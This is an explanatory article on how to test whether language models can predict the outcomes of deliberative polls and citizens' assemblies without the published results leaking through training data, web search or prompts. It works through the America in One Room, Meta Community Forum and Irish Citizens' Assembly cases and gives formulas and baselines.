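# Published deliberation results in training data, and how to test language models that predict considered opinion

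## Predicting what people would endorse after deliberation, and how the answer can leak

Reflective endorsement is what a person or group would approve of after learning the relevant facts and thinking or talking the matter through. Ordinary opinion polls do not measure it, because many respondents have given the question little thought. Political scientists have designed procedures that give people the facts and a chance to discuss them, then record their opinions. Researchers now ask whether large language models can predict the results without anyone running the procedure. The obvious test is to compare a model's prediction with the result of a past deliberation, but most of these results are public and may be in the model's training data.

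One reason to predict the results of deliberation is that holding one takes a great deal of time and money, which limits how often it can be done. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the appeal of a cheap preview that could show a policymaker which arguments come up, which groups might align and where disagreement persists. A tester can ask a model directly what share of a panel will support a proposal at the end, or set up persona agents (language models told to answer as a person with a given profile), let them debate and count their answers. Jang and colleagues did the latter with agents based on members of a real Korean panel.

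Another motive comes from work on getting AI systems to act on human values. Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, proposes that an extremely advanced AI should do what people would want it to do if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Leike (2023), in *Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models*, took up the idea because AI systems were already becoming involved in decisions that depend on values. Nobody can observe what people would want under Yudkowsky's conditions. A real deliberation is a modest version of that process, but it leaves a record that testers can use as a validation target, meaning the real result against which they score a prediction.

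Deliberations are arguably a good standard as well as an available one. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, use them to judge whether chatbots influence their users in a benign way. They argue that people who disagree about where opinion ought to move can still agree that balanced information and discussion with opponents are a legitimate way to move it. They also acknowledge that someone has to choose what the briefing includes, that the tradition behind the method is Western and liberal, and that results go out of date. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. A test on such data therefore scores a model against what one panel concluded, at one date, from one set of materials. A model could score worse for correctly predicting what people better informed than the panel would say.

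### How a deliberation produces a result

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised the method in 1988, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. An advisory committee with differing views checks the briefing material for balance and accuracy. Pollsters survey the sample before anyone in it sees that material. The participants then gather in one place, usually for a long weekend, and organisers split them at random into moderated small groups. Each group weighs the options and agrees on questions, which its members put to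 competing experts in plenary sessions. Before going home, the participants answer the same questionnaire again, in confidence. Where possible, a control group also answers the questionnaire both times, without the briefing or discussion.

Fishkin and colleagues ran one of the best-known examples, America in One Room, in Dallas in September 2019. It brought together 526 registered voters in groups of about 13, and 844 others served as the control group. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor") before the event and again at its end.

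Participants are not asked to reach a common position, so the result is a set of individual answers. The opinion shift on each question is the average answer after deliberation minus the average before. Shifts can be large. In a 2011 poll in South Korea, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent, while support for South Korean nuclear weapons fell from 53 to 34 per cent, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's website. The lab maintains that such changes represent what the wider public would conclude under the same conditions, but a prediction test only requires that the panel gave those answers.

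Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery. The members meet over several days, often on successive weekends, and vote on recommendations. The assembly in British Columbia had about 160 members. The validation target is the recommendation and, where the organisers report it, the vote count. Members work towards a shared answer, which can create social pressure, and deliberative polls use confidential questionnaires partly to avoid this. An assembly also yields far fewer numbers than a deliberative poll, and it gives no measure of opinion shift unless somebody surveyed the members at the start.

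Studies of individual reflection involve no group discussion. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tested whether careful thought changes how ordinary people judge well-known philosophical cases. In one case, Wanda reads the time off a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to be right at that moment, and the question is whether she knows what time it is. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control condition or to one of four ways to encourage reflection: a forced delay of 40 to 60 seconds, double pay for the "right" answer, being told they would have to explain their answers, or a mathematical puzzle beforehand. No participant answered the same question twice, so the results compare different groups of people, not the same person's answers before and after reflection.

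In five experiments with just over 1,800 people, Kneer and colleagues found little evidence that reflection changed people's judgments. They compared 18 reflection conditions with controls and saw some sign of influence in two, both in the same experiment, and one of those was not statistically significant on its own (p = .15). They could not exclude small effects, and they tested only brief, solitary reflection. Results may differ for moral questions. They cite an earlier experiment by Pizarro and colleagues in which asking for a "rational, objective" judgment changed how people assessed certain acts.

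Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier deliberative polls tested the parts of deliberation separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. A model that always answered "no change" would do well on Wanda's clock and badly on the South Korean poll, so a good score on one kind of study is weak evidence that a model would do well on another.

### What a model has read, and up to when

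A language model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. Learning to do this accurately takes an enormous amount of text. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) write in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that this text comes from the internet, including blog posts, social media comments, digitised books and Wikipedia. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts such text better. They then train it further on narrower material, for instance to make it follow instructions or give answers that human raters prefer. The training data at any of these stages can include a published deliberation result.

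The training cutoff is the date after which no text is supposed to have entered the training data. A deliberation reported before the cutoff may be in the data, and one that took place afterwards should not be. But Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, warn that the companies behind closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect, keep the training data secret and may go on adjusting a model after release. They cite research that casts doubt on the stated cutoffs, and another study in which identical prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o produced different results from month to month although the company had announced no change. A cutoff also doesn't prevent leaks when the model can search the web during the test.

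### Leakage and fair knowledge

Outcome leakage occurs when the model had access to the specific result it has to predict, either in training or during the test. This is narrower than exposure to the topic, and an experiment by Ludwig and colleagues illustrates the difference. They sampled 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and gave GPT-4o the first half of each bill's description. It completed 344 of them word for word. When instructed to disregard anything later than the bill's introduction, it still completed 330 exactly. The training data evidently included many of the bills.

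GPT-4o's exact completions are good evidence that the text of the bills leaked into its training data, but its accuracy in predicting whether they would pass is poor evidence that the outcomes leaked too. Ludwig and colleagues attribute that accuracy, 91.2 per cent for the House and 92.5 per cent for the Senate, to leakage. But only 7.4 per cent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 per cent the Senate, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been more accurate, at 92.6 and 94.0 per cent.

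A good predictor will know a lot about deliberation in general, and a test should not penalise that. Stanford News (2021) reported that America in One Room included 26 proposals on which Republicans and Democrats were extremely polarized, and that the parties moved closer together on 22 of them. A forecaster who infers that balanced discussion tends to soften partisan differences, and applies the idea to a new panel, is reasoning from experience. The forecast could still be wrong, because such regularities are only tendencies. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) notes that in earlier studies the spread of opinion sometimes rose after deliberation and sometimes fell. A model that recalls that a given panel voted 59 to 41 can report the result without predicting anything. A practical way to separate general knowledge from this kind of recall is to ask whether it would help predict a deliberation that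 nobody has held yet.

That question does not fully address the case where a model has learned a regularity from the same polls it is tested on. Suppose a model has learned that opinion converged on 22 of the 26 proposals, but has not learned any individual result. If it predicts convergence for all 26, it gets the direction right 85 per cent of the time, as would a political scientist who had read the same news story. But that figure comes from applying the rule to the data that produced it, and the rule may do worse on other polls. A tester could easily create this overlap by accident, because nine of the 65 proposals that Hewitt and colleagues collected come from America in One Room, and their collection is a natural choice for such a test. A recall test may also miss the problem, since models can benefit from exposure to a text without memorising it, as Ludwig and colleagues point out.

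Whether the model should get credit for using the rule depends on what the tester wants to claim. If the claim is only that the model knows the published literature on deliberation, using the rule is fair. If the claim is about future deliberations, the model should get credit for the rule only to the extent that the rule holds in polls outside the test. There is some sign that it does. In the older polls that Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed, most of whose proposals came from later events, the average distance between the parties shrank by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10. A tester can also derive the rule from other polls alone and check how well it would have scored on the ones in the test. Any accuracy the model achieves beyond that score needs another explanation, which might be insight or leakage.

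### The "no training leakage" condition

Some researchers show that a model matches human answers in some studies, then rely on it in others where no human answers exist. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) say this is valid only under a condition they call "No Training Leakage", which they take from Ludwig and colleagues. The model must not have been trained on any scenario in the population from which the test scenarios come. Otherwise, its average error on the test will tend to understate its error on the questions that have no human answers.

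Ludwig and colleagues compare the probability that the model was trained on a given item with the same probability once we know that the researcher picked the item for the test. If the two are equal, the choice of items carries no information about training, and the measured error is a fair guide to the error in the wider population. With published deliberations they are very unlikely to be equal, because a tester usually finds a poll because its results are online, which is also how the results reach a training set. The score then can't be extrapolated to future panels, since a model can score well on last year's panel by recalling its results, which doesn't help it forecast next year's.

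The condition, as Hullman and colleagues word it, covers the question as well as the answer, so it is stricter than a ban on leaked outcomes. The proposals at America in One Room came from the presidential campaign then under way, so even training data that ended before the event would contain many of them, though none of the results. A leaked result is clearly the worse fault in a test of predictions. The stricter condition is still useful, because a model trained on years of argument over a national tax proposal may be much less reliable on a local planning dispute that hardly anyone has written about.

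One way around the condition needs no clean data. Hullman and colleagues observe that if a researcher defines a finite population of scenarios and samples from it at random, the estimate holds for that population even if the model has memorised part of it. For deliberation, this could mean sampling at random from the Stanford archive. The score would accurately measure how well the model reproduces the archive's answers, but those answers are already known.

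Meeting the condition is also not enough for some purposes. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90 per cent of items correctly, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals computed from its labels contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time, because the errors were not spread evenly. A model that slightly overestimates how much one party's members change their minds and slightly underestimates it for the other's could cause the same problem in an estimate of how much deliberation narrows the gap between them.

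Few researchers check for leakage. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, in which only one study tested its models on novel scenarios. Researchers who want to rule out leakage must either use a model with documented training data or study events that verifiably happened after the model's training cutoff. The first option typically excludes the large proprietary models that best imitate human answers, because their makers disclose only a cutoff date.

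## Tracing what has been published about a deliberation

Before using a deliberation as a validation target, a tester needs to know what information about it was publicly available, and since when. This varies by question, because organisers publicise a few striking results and leave the rest in tables and data files. For each question, the tester should look for the earliest document that reveals the winning side, the exact percentages, the opinion shift or individual participants' answers.

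### America in One Room, release by release

The organisers' website is the natural place to start. For example, the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* page links to briefing materials, results, journal articles and dozens of news items published between July 2019 and August 2022.

The briefing book, which participants used at the event on 19–22 September 2019, set out policy proposals with arguments for and against each. It contains no results, so it can't leak an outcome, but a model trained on it still fails the stricter "no training leakage" condition.

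The results came out on 3 October, eleven days after the event ended. Helena's press release, *500+ Person “America In One Room” Deliberative Polling Experiment Shows Dramatic Shifts* (2019), gives percentages before and after deliberation for eight proposals. Support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 47 to 74 per cent, and support for a 15-dollar minimum wage fell from 54 to 39. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's executive summary covers 23 proposals, often by party. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Linked tables contain the rest of the 47 proposals. A model is more likely to have learned the eight results in the press release than a row in one of those tables, so it helps to record where the result for each test question was published.

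The press release and the summary don't quite match on a proposal to require zero carbon emissions from cars, trucks and buses. The press release reports that support fell from 66 to 55 per cent, while the summary reports that opposition rose from 34 to 45 per cent. Support and opposition add up to exactly 100 per cent both before and after deliberation, although the answer scale had a midpoint for people who leaned neither way. The press release's support figures probably include everyone who was not opposed. A tester who copied the target from the press release would score predictions against the wrong quantity.

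News coverage began before the event and grew quickly once the results were out. CNN and *The New York Times* ran several pieces each, and Barack Obama tweeted about the event. Local newspapers carried accounts by or about individual participants, which may show what a few of them thought but not how the whole sample answered. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, hosts its own copy of the executive summary in its entry *America in One Room Deliberative Poll on the 2020 Elections*, so a developer who excluded the Stanford website from the training data would still have collected the percentages.

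Fishkin and colleagues posted their article as a preprint on 20 August 2020, and the journal version appeared online on 27 July 2021, free to read and reuse. The article analyses average ratings on the 0 to 10 scale, and the press release doesn't give those averages. A model whose training data included the press release but not the article could get the direction of a shift right, but it would have no figure for the size in points. Another article, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, reports how participants voted about a year later. Anyone who wants to predict those votes needs to trace what has been published about them separately.

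Individual answers are public too. Fishkin and colleagues placed their data in the journal's online archive, and Wali and Tayyab (2026) state in *Before You Poll with LLMs* that the complete dataset is on Harvard Dataverse, a research data repository, under a CC0 licence. That licence waives the owner's rights, so anyone may copy the data or train a model on it. The questionnaire has 107 items, and the data include 13 personal attributes for each participant, such as party, age and income. If this table appeared only once in a model's vast training set, the model may well have retained little of it, since long columns of numbers are harder to memorise than a sentence in a news story. A model is much more likely to retain the answers if somebody deliberately trains it on the table.

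Researchers then copy the results into new places. Hewitt and colleagues put the code and data for DeliberationBench on GitHub and included the wording of the questions in their paper. The four proposals on benefits that DeliberationBench takes from America in One Room all appear in the 2019 executive summary, with percentages. One of them would give every newborn a government bond, and support for it fell from 43 to 13 per cent. A model trained in 2025 could therefore have seen these results, even though the version of the paper in conference proceedings is dated 15 July 2026, so a tester needs to know when a result first became public, not just when the benchmark was published. Wali and Tayyab have also posted the answers that their persona agents gave to the same questionnaire, so future models may be trained on wrong predictions alongside the real results.

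Dates in secondary sources also need checking. Hewitt and colleagues date another poll in the series, on democratic reform, to 2022. NORC, the research organisation that recruited the original sample, dates it to June 2023 in its press release *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform*, published on 10 August 2023. A tester who relied on the 2022 date would needlessly reject a model whose training data ended in early 2023. A date that was too late would be worse, because it would let a leaked result into the test.

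### A five-month gap and a live broadcast

Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a Community Forum on AI chatbots with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team on 28 and 29 October 2023. The organisers released the results in April 2024. If a model's training data really ended in January 2024, the data could have included information about the forum but not its results, unless somebody had leaked them.

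The releases differ in how much detail they give. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, a news item from the university centre that houses the lab, lists some of the questions and says that views of AI became more positive, but gives no percentages. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, gives the winning side on several questions. For instance, most participants would let a chatbot use past conversations to improve its answers if users know about it. She adds that views changed by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions, but does not say which ones. Trade press such as Social Media Today repeated the main findings.

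The final report, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), is far more detailed. It gives average before-and-after ratings for each proposal in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, covering 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in control groups. The tester has to choose whether a model should predict the participants' total change or only the change beyond that in the control group. For example, support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if the user isn't informed, fell by 0.69 points among German participants and 0.50 in the German control group, so deliberation can explain only about 0.19 points of the fall. The report gives both changes, and a model that has memorised one could still get the other wrong.

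In Ireland, the results became public immediately. The Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 considered the Eighth Amendment, the constitutional provision on the right to life of the unborn that kept most abortions illegal. It voted on 22 and 23 April 2017, and the chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, announced each result once officials had counted the ballots. The official transcript, Citizens' Assembly (2017), shows that the meeting was carried live on television and online. Its cover reads "strictly private and confidential", but the assembly's website links to it, so such a label doesn't show that a document stayed private.

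The Citizens' Assembly's page for that weekend lists the exact votes:

- Members voted 79 to 12 against keeping the provision in full.
- They voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than simply delete it.
- They voted 51 to 38 for a replacement that would explicitly let parliament legislate on abortion.
- On the Sunday, 64 per cent recommended that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons, though most of them wanted a time limit of 12 or 22 weeks.

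The *Irish Daily Mail* ran the last figure in a headline on Monday 24 April, "Citizens’ Assembly: 64% want abortion without restriction" (cited in Farrell, Suiter and Cunningham). The final report followed on 29 June, when Amnesty International (2017) described the same vote as a two-thirds majority. A model that answers "about two thirds" may therefore be recalling a paraphrase.

These votes show where members ended up but not how far they had moved. To measure that shift, a tester needs Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020). *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* reports that most members favoured liberalisation from the outset and that the assembly became more liberal as it went on. Which side won was public more than three years before this analysis of the shift was published.

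Later political events also gave hints about the assembly's results. In December 2017 a parliamentary committee recommended removing the provision, according to the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (2017). TheJournal.ie reported that 66.4 per cent voted Yes in the May 2018 referendum and that the amendment "has been repealed". Someone who knew only the referendum result could infer that the assembly had wanted change, and might guess close to 64 per cent. But the word "repealed" would lead them to the wrong answer on the assembly's second ballot, where simple deletion lost. Knowing about a later event can therefore raise the score on one question and lower it on another.

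### Similar deliberations as partial leaks

The result of one deliberation can also be a clue to the result of another, because organisers often repeat a format or a topic. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* describes the fifth event in the America in One Room series, and Meta's October 2024 forum expanded on the questions from its 2023 forum. The Meta forums' names are easy to confuse. Stanford calls the 2023 event the second Meta Community Forum, but "Second Community Forum" in the title of Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* refers to the 2024 event.

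The 2023 forum gives a rough idea of how strong such hints are, because the four countries deliberated separately on the same proposals. Chang and colleagues compare the change among participants with the change in the control group for 36 proposals. In the United States the difference was statistically significant on only four, and on three of those, opinion in the other three countries moved in the same direction. One of those three was a proposal to let chatbots use past conversations without informing the user, which lost support in all four countries.

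Over the whole list, the hint is weak. Excluding differences of zero, copying the direction from Brazil would get 23 of 33 American directions right, copying from Spain 21 of 35, and copying from Germany 19 of 34. Guessing that support always rises would get 22 of 35. Many of the smaller differences are probably noise, which no related result could help to predict. On this evidence, similar deliberations matter most for the large, clear shifts. A tester should list similar deliberations and check how well their results alone would predict the target.

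### Fine-tuning, web search and the tester's own prompts

Deliberation data can also reach a model by routes other than a general web crawl, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). Researchers have begun to fine-tune models on individual answers from published experiments to make them better at predicting such answers. The America in One Room data would suit this purpose well. Fine-tuning can take place long after the base model's cutoff, so the tester should ask the model's supplier which datasets they added.

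A result could also influence a model indirectly, through its developers' design choices. Broxmeyer writes that Meta shared the forum's results so that more companies could benefit from them, and that its own teams were reviewing the findings. A company that designed its chatbot to follow the panel's preferences might produce a model that tends to agree with the panel even if the report was not in its training data. These releases contain no evidence that any company did so, but the possibility arises only with deliberations about AI itself.

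If the model can search the web, the tester should switch search off, or at least log the pages the model opens. Uploaded files can also reveal the results. The Meta report contains both the proposals and the results, so a tester who uploads it to supply the proposals' wording also gives the model the results.

Even the questions can reveal results. Members in the Irish deliberation would reach ballot 4B only if they had rejected keeping the provision, chosen to replace or amend it, and chosen to give parliament explicit power to legislate. A prompt that presents ballot 4B as the next vote reveals which option won each of the three earlier votes. The members also revised ballot 4B during the weekend, so a tester who relies on the draft would ask about a different list of reasons for abortion from the one they voted on.

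Prompts may also end up in a later model's training data. Stoltz and colleagues report that OpenAI may train on ordinary ChatGPT users' prompts unless they opt out, but on prompts from enterprise customers and API users only if they opt in. OpenAI also keeps deleted prompts for 30 days. These terms can change, and outsiders have to trust the company to follow them. A question without its answer does limited harm, but some testers include solved examples in the prompt or ask a model to mark predictions against the real result. Doing either through a consumer account could put the results into the next model's training data.

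### Cutoff dates and canary strings

Developers may keep adjusting a model after its stated cutoff, so it is safer to use the last date on which anyone could have changed it. For downloadable weights, this is the day the developer published that exact file, since any later fine-tuning would produce a different file. For a model that runs on a company's servers, it may be the day of the test. By this standard, no model released in 2026 is safe to test on any of the three deliberations, whatever its stated cutoff.

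A few developers also publish the training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained its Pythia models on The Pile, a public collection of text. EleutherAI no longer offers The Pile for direct download because of copyright problems, but a tester who has a copy could search it for the name of a deliberation or a distinctive percentage from its results.

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that a dataset's creator adds to its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. A tester can also check whether a model can reproduce the string, since doing so would be strong evidence that the model was trained on a marked file.

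Canary strings work only if developers choose to filter for them, and filtering doesn't remove copies or paraphrases that lack the string. Adding one to the DeliberationBench files today would not affect the 2019 press release or models already trained on an unmarked copy. Processing can also separate the string from the data, for example when software splits a long table. A model that fails to reproduce the string may still have been trained on the file. Canary strings are therefore most useful for new files, such as a tester's own predictions and answer keys, provided every copy carries the string from the start.

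### A table for the audit

The table below uses America in One Room as a worked example, and the last column is blank for another target. A tester should fill it in separately for questions with different publication histories, and write "unknown" where no date or answer is available, since a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

| What to look for | What it can give away | America in One Room | Target under audit |
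|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing materials | Topics, arguments, sometimes wording | Used 19–22 September 2019 | |
| Results announcement | Winning side, headline percentages | 3 October 2019, eight proposals | |
| Summary or final report | Exact percentages, question-level shifts, results by group | 23 proposals in the summary, the rest in tables | |
| News and encyclopedia entries | Winning side, copied percentages | Results coverage from October 2019; Participedia copy | |
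| Preprint and journal article | Average ratings and shifts | 20 August 2020; 27 July 2021 | |
| Respondent-level data | Individual answers before and after | Harvard Dataverse, CC0; look up the deposit date | |
| Benchmarks and code repositories | Wording and results together | Nine proposals in DeliberationBench | |
| Similar deliberations, later votes | Likely direction | Later events in the same series | |
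| Fine-tuning data | Any of the above | Ask the model's supplier | |
| Search, uploads and earlier prompts | Any of the above | Check settings, files and logs | |
| Latest date the model could have changed | Whether each item above could be in the model | File's publication date, or test date if hosted | |

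## How leaked outcomes raise measured accuracy

An audit shows which results a model could have read. How much those results could have raised its score also depends on how many of them the model recalls and uses, and whether it recalls them correctly. The formula below combines these factors for questions with a right or wrong answer, such as which side won or whether support rose. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

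observed accuracy = a + c · m · (q − a)

- *a* is the accuracy the model would have without leakage.
- *c* is the share of outcomes that the model has had access to.
- *m* is the chance that it recalls and uses one of those outcomes.
- *q* is the chance that what it recalls is right.

The model answers a share c·m of the questions from memory, with accuracy q, and predicts the rest with accuracy a. Suppose a is 0.60, 80 per cent of the outcomes leaked, and the model recalls and uses half of those, always correctly. Then c·m is 0.4, and the observed accuracy is 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.76.

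From the score of 0.76 alone, the tester can't tell a model with a true accuracy of 0.76 and no leakage from one that guesses at random but recalls 52 per cent of the outcomes. The audit can narrow the possibilities. In the worst case, the model recalls every leaked outcome correctly, so m and q are both 1. If 30 per cent of the outcomes leaked, a score of 0.76 then implies an accuracy of about 0.66 on the other outcomes. If 80 per cent leaked, recall alone could account for the whole score.

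Leakage can also lower a score. If only 40 per cent of the outcomes a model recalls are correct, the observed accuracy in the first example falls to 0.52. A model could recall an outcome incorrectly if it confuses two events in a series, or if a later event, such as Ireland's repeal of the Eighth Amendment, misleads it. A poor score therefore doesn't prove that the outcomes were absent from the model's training data.

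The formula holds only if the questions that the model remembers are no easier than the others. Famous results may be easier to predict, in which case recall adds less. If the model would have got 90 per cent of the remembered questions right without recall, the observed accuracy is only 0.64, because the accuracy inside the brackets should be 0.90 for those questions instead of the overall 0.60.

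### Correlations rise even faster

For the size of opinion shifts, a tester will often report the correlation between predicted and actual values. Suppose a model's untainted predictions correlate with the actual shifts at r = 0.30, and its final answers mix those predictions with the true values, giving the truth a weight w of 0.3. If both have the same mean and spread, the correlation becomes:

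[(1 − w)r + w] / √[(1 − w)² + w² + 2w(1 − w)r] = 0.51 / 0.84 ≈ 0.61

The share of variation that the predictions account for (the square of the correlation) rises from 9 to 37 per cent. Even a model whose own predictions were uncorrelated with the outcomes (r = 0) would reach a correlation of 0.39. None of the answers has to match the published figure exactly, so a tester who looks only for exact matches could miss this kind of leak.

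Even the best forecast made without seeing the results can correlate only so highly with the measured shifts, because those shifts partly reflect chance, such as who happened to be on the panel. Hewitt and colleagues note that noise of this kind weakens their own correlations. If 64 per cent of the variation between measured shifts is real and the rest is noise, even a perfect forecast of the real shifts would correlate with the measured ones at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64. A model that has memorised the published figures can exceed this limit because it reproduces the noise as well. A correlation well above the limit is therefore a warning sign of memorisation, although it can also arise by chance when there are few questions.

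### A false trend towards deeper reflection

Leakage can do more than raise an average. A tester may want to know whether a model gets worse as the reflection it has to predict gets deeper, for instance from a minute's thought to a weekend poll to a citizens' assembly that meets for months. If the assemblies on the hardest questions were also the most famous, leakage can reverse the trend. In this invented example, recall is always correct:

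| Kind of reflection | Accuracy without leakage | Share of outcomes recalled and used (c·m) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, individual | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Weekend deliberative poll | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Long citizens' assembly | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The model seems to predict the assemblies best, although it does no better than a coin toss on them when it can't recall the outcome. If the model makes no errors on the outcomes it recalls, its measured error is its true error multiplied by the share of outcomes it does not recall. That gives 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the assemblies and 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 for brief reflection. This matters most to anyone who hopes to rely on models for questions that no panel has considered, because the false trend makes models look most reliable on the questions that require the hardest thinking.

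In ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the bias probably runs the other way. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. Similarly, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that easier programming problems were more likely to have an equivalent in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. It is plausible, though still a conjecture, that famous deliberations reverse this pattern, since national newspapers covered the Irish vote on abortion, while a study of stopped clocks is read mostly by philosophers.

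To check whether leaked outcomes explain a difference in accuracy between kinds of reflection, a tester can compare them only among outcomes with similar publicity. Famous assemblies can supply some of the little-known outcomes, such as the result of the Irish assembly's second ballot.

### Final opinions flatter a model that copies the starting point

Even without leakage, a model can score well on a test without predicting the effect of deliberation. Most panels end up fairly close to where they began, so a model that repeats the starting opinion will come close to the final one. It can often learn the starting opinion from ordinary polls, which are a legitimate source but don't show how deliberation changes opinion.

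The America in One Room data show how large this credit can be. Wali and Tayyab report average answers to five statements about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party, on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 10 (agree). They also gave persona agents the briefing material and measured how their answers changed:

| Statement about the other side | Participants before | Participants after | Participants' shift | GPT-5.1 agents' shift | Gemini 2.0 Flash agents' shift |
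|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know enough | 5.97 | 5.96 | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| Believe untrue things | 7.67 | 7.37 | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| Are not thinking clearly | 6.03 | 4.61 | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| Have good reasons | 5.02 | 6.02 | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Look out for their own interests | 7.52 | 7.17 | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |

Using the "before" column as a forecast of the "after" column gives a correlation of 0.70 and an average error of only 0.62 points. But this forecast leaves out every change that deliberation produced, including the fall of 1.41 points on whether the other side is thinking clearly. When forecasts are scored on shifts, it gets no credit for direction because its predicted shift is always zero.

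Individual answers show the same problem. On the 47 policy proposals, 33 per cent of participants' answers were identical before and after deliberation, and 52 per cent were within one point. A model that repeated each person's first answer would therefore be exactly right about a third of the time.

Shifts are the better target, but the tester has to choose between individual shifts and shifts in the group average. Individual answers to the five statements moved by an average of 2.09 points, far more than the group averages did, because many people moved in opposite directions. Some of that movement occurs because people are inconsistent when they answer the same question twice, and the tester can measure how much with a control group. Some surveys, including those described in *Beyond Polarization*, also offer a "no opinion" option. If more people choose a number the second time, the average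 can move even though nobody has changed their mind, so the tester should use only people who chose a number both times.

The measured shift also depends on which starting point the tester subtracts. On the statement about untrue beliefs, the GPT-5.1 agents started at 4.47, far below the real participants' 7.67, and ended at 4.93. Subtracting the agents' own start gives a rise of 0.46 points, although the participants' ratings fell. Subtracting the participants' start instead gives a fall of 2.74 points, nine times the real one. Wali and Tayyab use the agents' own start to isolate the effect of the briefing.

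One alternative is to put the real starting opinion in the prompt, but this may push the model towards predicting no change. Jang and colleagues, whose agents also failed to reproduce a real Korean panel's opinion changes, found that about half of their agents changed sides when the prompt omitted their starting position. Restating it in one line sharply reduced movement in all six models. When the researchers asked agents the same question again without any discussion, 16 per cent of their main model's answers changed. A tester should run the same check and subtract the movement that comes from asking twice.

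Asking a model to predict the shift in opinion instead of the final figure does not protect a test against leakage, because the shift can be calculated from any news story that gives support before and after deliberation.

### Which baselines to report

A prediction score means little unless readers can compare it with a trivial method's score on the same questions. For final opinions, the obvious baseline is the panel's starting opinion. If the question is which side will win, the baseline picks the side that was ahead at the start. For shifts in opinion, one baseline predicts no change on every question, and another predicts the average shift from other deliberations.

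Predicting "no change" on the five statements above gives an average error of 0.62 points. The GPT-5.1 agents had an average error of 1.15 and the Gemini agents 1.34, so both did worse than that forecast. The results of America in One Room had been public for six years when Wali and Tayyab ran the models, so a model can evidently have the chance to read about an event and still gain nothing from it. One reason is that the 2019 press release gave figures only for policy proposals. Another is that each agent answered as one person, so a remembered average would not have told it what to answer.

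For the average-shift baseline, the tester has to code all questions in the same direction. Agreeing that the other side has good reasons is charitable, while agreeing with any of the other four statements is hostile. Wali and Tayyab average the raw numbers, which gives a shift of −0.21 for participants and −1.36 for Gemini, and conclude that Gemini overshoots by a factor of 6.5. But participants agreed more with the charitable statement after deliberating, which cancels much of the drop in their agreement with the hostile ones. With the charitable statement reversed, hostility fell by 0.62 points among participants and 1.31 among the Gemini agents, so Gemini still overshoots, but only by a factor of about two.

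Using the corrected average of 0.62 for each of the five statements gives an error of 0.48 points, which is lower than the error from predicting "no change". This comparison uses hindsight, because the average was calculated from the same five statements. A real test should use an average from other polls.

The direction of coding affects correlations too. Gemini's shifts correlate with the participants' at 0.74 as reported, but at 0.32 once the coding of the charitable statement is reversed, while its average error stays at 1.34. Five questions are too few for either correlation to mean much, but reversing the coding can also change correlations in larger tests. Correlations also don't measure whether predicted effects are too large. Hullman and colleagues describe two large comparisons in which models' predicted effects correlated with those in human experiments at roughly 0.5 and 0.85,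 but were too large on average. A tester should therefore report the average error next to the correlation.

Comparing a score with these baselines shows whether it is impressive but can't rule out leakage, because a model that has memorised the results will beat all of them.

### What controlled experiments show about recall

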